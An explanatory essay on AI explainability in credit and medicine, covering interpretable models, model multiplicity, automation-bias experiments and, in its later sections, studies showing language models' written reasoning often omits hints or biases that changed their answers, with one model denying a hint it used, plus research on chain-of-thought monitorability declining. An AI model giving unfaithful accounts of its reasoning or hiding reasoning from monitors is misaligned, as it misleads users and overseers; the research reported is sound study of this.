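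These networks help most when data are scarce. With 750 past loans, Baesens and colleagues' best network had an AUC of 0.700, against 0.677 for CatBoost and 0.673 for logistic regression. With 30,000 loans, its lead over CatBoost shrank to less than 0.01. A large lender therefore gives up less by staying with a readable model than a small lender with a new product does. The network also underestimated the average default rate on all 14 datasets, by a mean of 1.4 percentage points, whereas logistic regression was almost exactly right on average.

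Images are harder, because a single pixel has no meaning that a scorecard could use. For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. The network calculates its answer from these comparisons, and Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) goes further and claims that interpretable models can solve even the hardest image benchmarks.

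But a network like this is only partly readable, since it learns its own measure of similarity. If it matched part of an X-ray to part of an earlier X-ray from a patient with a collapsed lung, a radiologist still couldn't tell whether the match was based on the lung or the tube, just as with a saliency map.

Free text raises a similar problem. A lender could have a language model turn an applicant's letter into inputs such as "lost job: yes" and put those into a scorecard. Anyone could read the scorecard, but it wouldn't show how the language model arrived at "yes". A loan officer could at least check that answer against the letter.

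### What reading a model doesn't settle

An equation can be transparent and still be too long for anyone to read. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Reading the graph of every term, at a minute each, would take about 74 hours, and another asthma problem could easily go unnoticed. The model can still give a faithful list of what raised one patient's risk, such as 19 hospital stays in the past year, but that list doesn't mean anyone has checked the whole model.

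A readable model can also disadvantage a group without using group membership. With the same cut-off for everyone, Bin Tareaf and colleagues' EBM detected past heart attacks less often in women than in men, by 12.8 percentage points. Deleting every term that involved sex left a gap of 4.3 points, because other inputs, such as smoking, differ between men and women. Separate cut-offs for men and women reduced the gap to about one point, both in the EBM and in an unreadable tree ensemble. Reading the EBM helped explain the gap, but measuring and narrowing it didn't require a readable model. A US lender generally couldn't use separate cut-offs, since credit law forbids treating applicants differently because of their sex.

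The graphs also don't show causes. In the pneumonia model, the risk of death jumps at age 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement or a change of health insurance might explain this, but they can't rule out a quirk of the data. They also warn that adding or removing one input and retraining the model can change the graphs for the other inputs.

### Two good models, two different refusals

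Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants and enough money for 800 loans. It looks at how often similar people defaulted in the past:

| Card use | Account | Applicants | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Old | 700 | 35 |
| High | Old | 100 | 30 |
| Low | New | 100 | 30 |
| High | New | 100 | 60 |

Model A refuses everyone with high card use, and Model B refuses everyone with a new account. Each approves 800 people, of whom 65 will default, and no rule based on these two facts can do better. The models' decisions differ for 200 people. Marta has high card use and an old account, so A refuses her and B approves her.

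Researchers call this model multiplicity. If the lender uses A, a notice that gives "card use" as the reason is accurate, and anyone can read the model behind it. But she was also refused because the lender chose A when B would have served it equally well, and the notice won't mention that. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work that calls this a "crisis of justifiability".

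Rudin's case also relies on multiplicity, arguing that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably readable. Having many such models also makes individual refusals somewhat arbitrary. But it can benefit applicants too, since a lender can look among equally accurate models for one that refuses fewer people from a disadvantaged group.

Two models can make the same decisions based on different factors. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit models whose decisions matched in every case, although gender influenced one and the other relied on income and tax history.

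The disagreement may often be milder than in the example. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found that similarly accurate models of reoffending agreed much more than in the theoretical worst case. Where the models disagree, the paper suggests giving each prisoner the lowest of the predicted risks. A lender that did the same would approve everyone whom either A or B accepts. That would add 100 loans and 30 defaults, which few lenders would tolerate.

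An easier option is to find out whose result depends on the choice of model. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes measuring, for each person, how often equally good models disagree. The lender could then send Marta's application to a loan officer and let the software decide the 800 cases on which A and B agree.

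## Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Regulators and firms often rely on a nurse or loan officer to notice when a model's recommendation is wrong. An explanation can describe exactly how the model reached its recommendation and still be of little use to that person. Researchers test whether explanations help by giving participants a mix of right and wrong recommendations, showing explanations to only some participants, and counting how often each group follows the advice.

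### Agreeing more without catching more

Explanations may lead people to agree with a system more often, to decide better on average, or to reject more of its wrong recommendations. Take an invented example in which a loan officer sees 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 80 of them right and 20 wrong:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 60 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
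| Wrong recommendations rejected | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| All recommendations followed | 70 | 84 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 80 |

The officer catches fewer errors with explanations, so the whole rise in correct decisions, from 70 to 80, comes from doubting the system less when it is right. The company that sells the system could still truthfully advertise that rise. If the system were right in only 30 cases out of 100 and the officer behaved the same way, explanations would lower the number of correct decisions from about 58 to 55.

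In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations made people's decisions more accurate on average, but also made them follow the advice more often, whether or not it was right. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI help improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further.

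For human oversight, the rejected errors matter most. A reviewer who agrees with a right recommendation hasn't changed anything.

### Heatmaps from a biased model

The best-known medical experiment on this question appeared in the journal JAMA in 2023. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, each participant reviewed nine cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were present.

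The participants did the first two cases alone, the next six with a model's ratings, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. Along with the ratings, 226 randomly chosen participants also saw saliency heatmaps laid over the X-ray, while the other 231 saw only the ratings.

Some of the models were reasonably accurate. The researchers had trained others to be biased, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

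Working alone, participants were right 73% of the time. With the models, their accuracy changed by:

| | Rating only | Rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased models lowered participants' diagnostic accuracy by eleven points. Heatmaps recovered only about two of those points, and this effect wasn't statistically significant. Most of the drop came from participants diagnosing diseases that the patients didn't have. Jabbour had expected people to notice the problem, because the team had made it as obvious as it could by putting the heatmaps' colour entirely on irrelevant parts of the image.

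This was an online survey with younger-than-average participants, and clinicians with more training in heatmaps might do better. There may also be a sensible reason to ignore an odd heatmap. Saporta and colleagues found that the hottest point often misses the finding even when the network's diagnosis is right, so a doctor could assume that the heatmap is wrong rather than the diagnosis. Still, the result raises doubts about the FDA's exemption for software whose basis a clinician can independently review, because many participants followed the recommendation even though its basis was visible and plainly bad.

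### Trials with doctors

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate of this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced ones.

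Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. After statistical adjustment, those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other half.

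Neither study compared advice with and without explanations. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result for explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with a short description and at least one scan. Some radiologists worked alone. The rest saw advice from the language model GPT-4, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

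In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time when they saw its reasoning, and between 25.0% and 30.6% of the time when they saw the plain diagnosis. These figures don't really support the study's conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise and correct GPT-4's errors. The gain in accuracy seems to have come instead from radiologists following right diagnoses somewhat more often when they saw the reasoning, and from GPT-4 being right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 15 when it didn't. When the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference.

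The list of five diagnoses did clearly worse. When its first suggestion was wrong, radiologists still chose that diagnosis at least 63% of the time. Readers may assume a list is complete and stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it.

Much of the other research is weak. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the saliency map was too small to distinguish from chance.

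Most of these studies used written cases, and doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in actual clinics, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart. This is decent evidence that the doctors didn't copy the chatbot's text wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught its errors.

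### Loan officers, investors and refused applicants

In finance, the largest experiment is Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues' *Credit where credit is due* (2025), a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. The researchers asked 8,860 British adults to imagine being each of five credit applicants and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision on each. Three of the five decisions were wrong. Participants earned money for right answers, and the researchers warned them that the algorithm could make errors.

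All participants saw some explanation. The comparison group saw a list of all the data available to the algorithm, where each item came from, and the average for past applicants. A second group saw only the factors the algorithm had used, with their importance and direction, much like the output of SHAP. A third group saw those factors together with the sources and averages, and a fourth also saw the exact decision rule.

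| Error in the decision | Caught with the data list | Change with factors only | Change with factors, data and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry in the applicant's data | 92% | +2 points | No change |
| Reliance on a single fact | 77% | −6 points | −18 points |
| Failure to consider relevant facts | 51% | −11 points | −20 points |

People were very good at spotting a wrong entry, whatever they were shown. But the more they learned about how the algorithm worked, the less often they challenged bad logic and the more confident they became. Among those shown the data list, 72% felt able to challenge a wrong decision, and the share was four to six points higher in the groups that did worse.

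In one of the logic-error cases, the algorithm refused an applicant earning £180,000 a year solely because of debt-collection accounts. Belton and colleagues count this refusal as a mistake because they predicted that he would keep up his payments. A cautious lender might disagree, so the results for wrong data are clearer than those for bad logic.

Counterfactual explanations did better in Cau and Spano's *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), in which 288 online participants each decided on eight loan requests. They improved accuracy compared with other kinds of AI help, which lists of factors didn't, although participants found them harder to understand. However, the benefit appeared mainly when the AI was right, because people then followed it more readily.

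Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* provides some evidence from a field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both a lot of information about the applicant and the machine's explanations. The combination also reduced gender bias, apparently because it made evaluators rethink cases.

AI help can also distribute errors less evenly. Jung, a researcher at the University of Illinois, found that loan officers using generative AI were more likely to follow suggestions to approve poor-quality loans when the applicant had a male name.

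There is very little evidence on whether explanations help investment clients catch mistakes. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to study whether clients benefit when a human takes part in producing AI advice. That is a different question from whether Jonas could tell from his suitability report that a fund was wrong for him.

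The evidence may be even thinner for refused applicants. Belton's participants judged invented people whose true details were on the screen. Nobody seems to have sent different kinds of notices to people who had really been refused credit and counted how many found an error in their file, got it corrected or later obtained a loan. Congress had these benefits in mind when it required the notices fifty years ago.

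### Why errors go unnoticed

Time pressure is the most obvious reason people miss an AI's mistakes, but it can't be the only one. The FDA cites it for urgent care, yet the radiologists in Spitzer's study had no time limit and still followed more than a quarter of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses.

People may also treat an explanation as a sign of competence. A system that cites blood pressure and heart rate seems medically competent, whether or not it is right about the patient. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent language models make this worse, but found no study that had tested it directly. The kind of explanation matters. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people followed wrong recommendations 62.0% of the time without explanations, 62.5% with lists of factors, and 70.9% when shown the outcome the system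 predicted for each choice.

Belton and colleagues also suggest that someone who sees the algorithm's rule may check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the rule is sensible. Their experiment wasn't designed to test this idea, but it would explain why adding the exact rule hurt people's judgement of bad logic so much.

The most convincing reason is that an explanation usually gives the reader no independent way to check the recommendation. If a model refuses Marta a loan because of a missed payment, the loan officer learns that the payment mattered but not whether she missed it. Marta does know, so the explanation is far more useful to her. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify. Being able to check independently would also explain the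 advantage of experienced radiologists, who can compare the suggestion with their own reading of the scan. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a dermatology experiment in which explanations increased automation bias in lay people, while experienced doctors were more resistant to wrong advice.

Finally, some people choose not to see explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants overrode it more often. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations.

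### Designs that did better, and what they cost

Cognitive forcing makes people form their own view before they see the recommendation, or slows them down in some other way. According to Mishra and colleagues, it reduces reliance on wrong advice but takes more effort. Cau and Spano describe a study of nutrition advice in which people who enjoy demanding thinking did better than others, yet liked these designs less than simple explanations. A lender that required independent thought about every application would lose much of the staff time the software was supposed to save.

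A simpler approach is to warn people about particular cases. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, averaged from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

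The traffic light gives the doctor a second opinion rather than an explanation of ChatGPT's recommendation, which is closer to the independent information that explanations lack. But the hospital has to pay for three more assessments of every case, and if all the models make the same mistake, a green light may well make the doctor less careful than no light would.

Less directive advice can make decisions worse. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 228 US critical care physicians and six difficult sepsis cases. One group saw a single recommended treatment, another saw two or three options to consider, and a third saw treatments to avoid. The physicians chose what an expert panel considered the best treatment in 47.1% of cases without AI, 56.3% with a single recommendation,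 47.9% with options to consider and 42.9% with treatments to avoid.

None of these formats was significantly better than no AI. But always following the single recommendation would have produced the best treatment only 31.8% of the time, so the physicians were clearly not accepting it automatically. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a similar but better treatment. One wrote that it felt as if someone was watching and judging the decision. Physicians who saw several options complained about contradictory suggestions.

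Managers can also ask staff to be more critical. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports on a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations. It isn't clear how long the effect lasts once officers return to a full workload.

### Should validation replace explanation?

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue that hospitals should stop relying on explanations of individual outputs and demand better evidence that the system works. They argue that a heatmap shows which part of an image influenced a network's output but not which feature in that part mattered, and that doctors assume it was the feature they would have used themselves. They think explanations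 can help developers examine a model as a whole but can't assure a doctor that a particular recommendation is right. They would instead rely on thorough testing, including on patients from other hospitals.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors have never insisted on knowing how their tools work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Doctors have also adopted treatments that had a persuasive rationale but turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is patchy, good testing is a better guide than a plausible explanation. He would allow an opaque system only for the uses in which testing has shown it to be reliable.

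*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, takes a similar approach. It lists seven questions to ask before trusting an AI tool, including whether the study covered similar patients, what happens when the model is wrong and who is accountable. None of the questions is about whether the tool explains its outputs.

One example of such evidence is a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI software marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram's risk, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

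Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary screening, without more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, though this could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that using AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. A health service can decide to adopt the system based on these figures without knowing why it gave any particular mammogram a high score. Because the trial tested AI screening as a whole, it doesn't show whether the marks on the images helped.

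Including radiologists in the test matters because a model can perform well alone without helping doctors much. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

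A model's average performance can also hide weaknesses. Before their experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues evaluated their sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients and estimated that its treatments were better overall than those the doctors had chosen, but not in some kinds of complex case. Jabbour's biased model would pass a test on patients under 80 but fail one on older patients without pneumonia. In that case, testing the model on a few hundred well-chosen scans would be a better safeguard than providing a heatmap with every scan.

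The comparison with drugs also has limits. An aspirin tablet doesn't change from year to year, but a software company may update its model every few months, and the trial's results might no longer hold after any update. In lending, an equivalent trial would require the bank to grant loans to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, and to accept the losses.

A trial also doesn't help one person contest one decision. Even with AI, the Swedish programme missed about one cancer in five. A woman whose cancer it missed can learn from the trial how often this happens, but to find out whether someone should have seen hers, she needs another radiologist to look at the original images. Likewise, even if a trial with 100,000 borrowers proved that Marta's lender has an excellent model, her refusal would still rest on someone else's missed payment. To contest it, she needs to see that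 entry and where it came from. In the British experiment, 92% of people caught this kind of error from the data list, without learning how the algorithm had weighed anything.

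## Can a language model explain its own recommendation?

When a loan officer asks a language model why it recommended refusing Marta, the model generates more text, and experiments show that such text often leaves out something that changed the recommendation. The officer still gets a fluent, plainly worded answer about Marta's file within seconds, which seems much more useful to an applicant than a table of Shapley values.

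### How the recommendation and the reasons come about

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It takes in Marta's file and the lender's instructions, calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Suppose the lender asks for a decision followed by reasons, and the model gives "refuse" a probability of 70% and "approve" 30%. Once it has picked "refuse", every later token depends on text that already contains the refusal, so the model will most likely continue with the kind of reasons people give for refusals. If it had picked "approve", it would probably have given reasons for approving the same file.

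No step in this procedure extracts the model's stated reasons from the calculation that produced "refuse". The model can reuse intermediate results from that calculation, so its reasons may be right. But developers mostly train models to write text that people find helpful, and they can't easily reward accurate explanations of the calculation when they don't know which explanations are accurate.

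Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is more likely to explain the answer than reasoning it writes afterward. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that a model can do only a limited amount of reasoning in one pass, so on a hard problem it writes down an intermediate result and uses that as input for the next step. This text is called a chain of thought. If the model first works out that repayments would take 45% of Marta's income and then recommends a refusal, the 45% was an input to the recommendation. Other facts in her file may also have affected the recommendation without appearing in the text.

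| Type of text | What it offers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | Steps that were available when the model produced the answer | Whether something else decided it |
| Explanation requested afterwards | Reasons that fit the answer | Whether they played any part in it |
| Citation to a document | A place to check a statement | Whether the document influenced the answer |

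### Planting a reason

Researchers don't know a model's true reasons, so they plant one in the question and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues added cues to their questions, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

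Anthropic's 2025 study applied this test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation isn't necessarily a complete one. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using the hint.

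Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights anyone can download:

1. Ask each model 498 multiple-choice questions and record its answers.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes it is right.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. There were 10,276.
4. Have another language model judge whether the reasoning acknowledges relying on the hint.

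The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Larger models weren't reliably better. The rate also varied greatly by type of hint, from 79.4% for a supposedly leaked answer key to 53.9% for the professor's opinion and 35.5% for a claim that the model had given the same answer before. Real files often contain such opinions and earlier answers. Marta's might include a broker's comment or last year's automated assessment, and a patient's notes often include another doctor's suspicion.

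These percentages depend heavily on how they are measured. A second method, which first searched the reasoning for telltale words, gave an overall rate of 82.6% and a rate of 97.3% for the professor's opinion. The reasoning usually mentioned the professor, but it was often unclear whether the answer depended on that opinion. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's, partly because Young's hints were more explicit. A bank therefore can't apply a published faithfulness figure to its own loan files.

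### The part that people get to read

Applicants and doctors usually see the final answer, not the reasoning before it. Young found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. This word search is a crude method, but it is unlikely to account for such a large gap by itself.

The firm using the model may not see the full reasoning either. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026, OpenAI supplied summaries of its models' reasoning, not the original text. Anthropic offered the full text or a summary, but some of its models omitted the reasoning by default. The "reasoning" a lender files with Marta's application may therefore be a paraphrase written by a model.

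*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the hint test is too strict because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might lead the model to consider an option, and the steps it then writes might produce the answer. The text would be incomplete but not false. That may be good enough for a developer looking for faults, but not for a refusal notice if the missing part is a principal reason.

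Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, found that a model's ability to reason without writing anything down improves with better pretraining (the stage in which it learns to predict text) and with some changes in architecture. Later training can also make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect proxies but conclude that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that models now solve more hard problems without visible reasoning.

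Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. It helped in all three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. However, a text can predict an output without explaining it. For example, "This is a weak application" makes a refusal easy to predict but doesn't tell Marta why the application is weak.

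### Tests on medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, then repeated the questions with an added line that named a wrong option as the correct answer.

| Model | Chose the wrong option | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | Almost never |
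| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | Almost never |

The three models' accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points when a hint presented a wrong answer as fact. It's understandable that a model would accept what a user presents as fact, and newer models have since replaced all three. More worryingly, most of the explanations would have given a doctor medical arguments for a wrong diagnosis without mentioning the hint that led to it. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, but Claude chose the wrong option about as often as the other two models.

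Afolabi and colleagues also asked the models to quote the passage in the question that supported each step of their reasoning. They then blacked out these passages one at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time, which they take as a sign that many of the steps were not real reasons. This evidence is weaker than the hint results because exam questions often contain several clues to the same disease, so removing one may not change the answer even if the model used it.

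A model can answer correctly and still give an explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested 150 such questions and found that explanations of correct answers were often less faithful than explanations of wrong ones. A hospital that checks only whether the diagnoses are right will learn little about whether the explanations given with them are faithful.

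### Changing one detail about an applicant

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for details that influence models' loan decisions but go unmentioned in their reasoning. A language model suggested details that might matter, and the researchers created two versions of each application that differed only in one of these details. They counted a detail as an unmentioned influence if it shifted approvals by more than chance would explain and the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

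One such detail was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Across 2,500 invented applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 92 extra approvals. Where the decision changed, the model cited religion in its reasoning only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, it rejected one version, saying the applicant's debts were too high relative to income, and approved the other, saying good credit outweighed the same debts. Either explanation would look sensible to a loan officer, who would have to see both to suspect that religion had made the difference.

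The 12.4% may make the reasoning look somewhat worse than it was. The researchers ran each version once, and a language model can give different answers to the same file, so some decisions may have changed by chance. In those cases, the reasoning was right not to mention religion. *How to train your model organism* (2026) avoids this problem by training models to have a known bias, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and then asking for their reasoning. Researchers then know what a faithful explanation must mention.

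The reasons a model gives for its lending decisions can be biased even when the decisions aren't. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations with altered copies. Each copy had the details of a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. Four small open models decided on both versions and chose reasons from the nine standard codes that US mortgage lenders report. Three refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. In the most extreme case, Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, one model refused 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the copies.

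When a model refused both versions, its reasons often differed. These are some of the larger gaps:

| Model and neighbourhood | Reason given | Minority version | White version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, Hispanic, New York | Collateral | 39.7% | 25.4% |
| Llama-Open-Finance, Hispanic, New York | Insufficient cash | 35.3% | 18.0% |
| Llama-Open-Finance, Black, Georgia | Credit history | 52.6% | 45.9% |
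| Mistral, Hispanic, New York | "Other" | 51.3% | 7.7% |

The credit-history row shows a more basic problem than the gap, because the model gave this reason in about half the refusals for both kinds of neighbourhood, although the files had no information about credit history. Copying this reason into a notice would break Regulation B, and so would "other", which isn't specific. Mistral refused the two versions at almost the same rate, so checking only its refusal rates would have missed these problems.

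Telling the models to be fair didn't reliably help. An instruction to ignore the neighbourhood cut Llama-3.1's average gap in refusals from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling the model to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Instructions to avoid discrimination also made the models more likely to give "other" as a reason for the minority version.

These results probably overstate the danger for a careful lender. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters, the files lacked credit scores and savings, and each file stated the share of minority residents in the neighbourhood, which a lender would be unwise to show any model. The researchers also didn't put their instructions in the format each model was trained on, which may have made the instructions to be fair less effective.

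A recent medical audit was more reassuring. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations on written pain cases, changing the patients' race and sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. However, the study measured the models' decisions rather than their reasons, and a smaller part of it couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid recommendations.

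The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's race or sex. Depending on the model and its settings, the same white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. A patient who got the lower dose might have got the higher one if the hospital had bought another product, and a written rationale is unlikely to include that.

### What a citation establishes

Suppose a language model advises stopping a patient's blood thinner five days before surgery and cites page 12 of the hospital's guideline. If a pharmacist opens that page and finds the same advice for patients like this one, she has good grounds for following it, however the model arrived at it. The guidelines in the FDA's kidney example allow the same kind of check.

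The citation doesn't show that page 12 influenced the advice. Some systems search for documents before answering, but others can produce the answer first and then find a document to support it. The citation also doesn't show that the model used all the relevant information. For example, page 30 might say that patients with kidney failure need a longer gap.

Models also sometimes cite documents that don't exist, or real ones that don't support the statement. The second mistake is harder to catch because the title looks right, and checking that the document exists won't reveal it. A hospital can measure both by having a pharmacist look up the passages cited for 200 statements from the system's answers and count how many statements the passages support, contradict or don't address.

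Lenders can cite entries in an applicant's file. A citation such as "Missed payment in March, credit-bureau file, line 14" shows the applicant exactly which entry to dispute, even if the model's account of how it weighed that entry is false.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it calculates between input and output, instead of its text. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. The researchers copied activations from text that signalled a patient's sex or race into a run where the model was reading a medical case, then asked for a ranked list of possible diagnoses.

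Switching the internal signal between male and female moved the correct diagnosis by an average of 0.24 places on the list, and switching it between Black and white moved the diagnosis by 0.08 places. Both effects were statistically significant. Changing the patient's sex in the text had a similar effect to switching the internal signal for sex. These results are stronger evidence than a written rationale because the researchers changed part of the calculation and observed the result.

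This is still far from an explanation of one patient's diagnosis. The test used only one case for sex and another for race, and a shift of a quarter of a place on a list may not change what a doctor does. Patching also tests only factors that someone already suspects, so it can't produce a complete list of reasons. It requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital or bank that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

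A signal inside a model also may not affect its decision. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a model's internals as biased, although the model approved mortgages equally often for applicants with typically Black and typically white names. This finding would give a supervisor reason to keep testing the model, but an applicant couldn't conclude from it that race had caused her refusal.

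### What a bank or hospital can truthfully write

Suppose a language model recommends refusing Marta's application because of "a recent missed payment and unstable employment". Her lender can truthfully write that software reviewed her application and recommended a refusal, but it can't give unstable employment as its own reason just because that reason appears in the model's text. Regulation B covers every refusal, so this applies even though the American guidance on model risk excludes language models.

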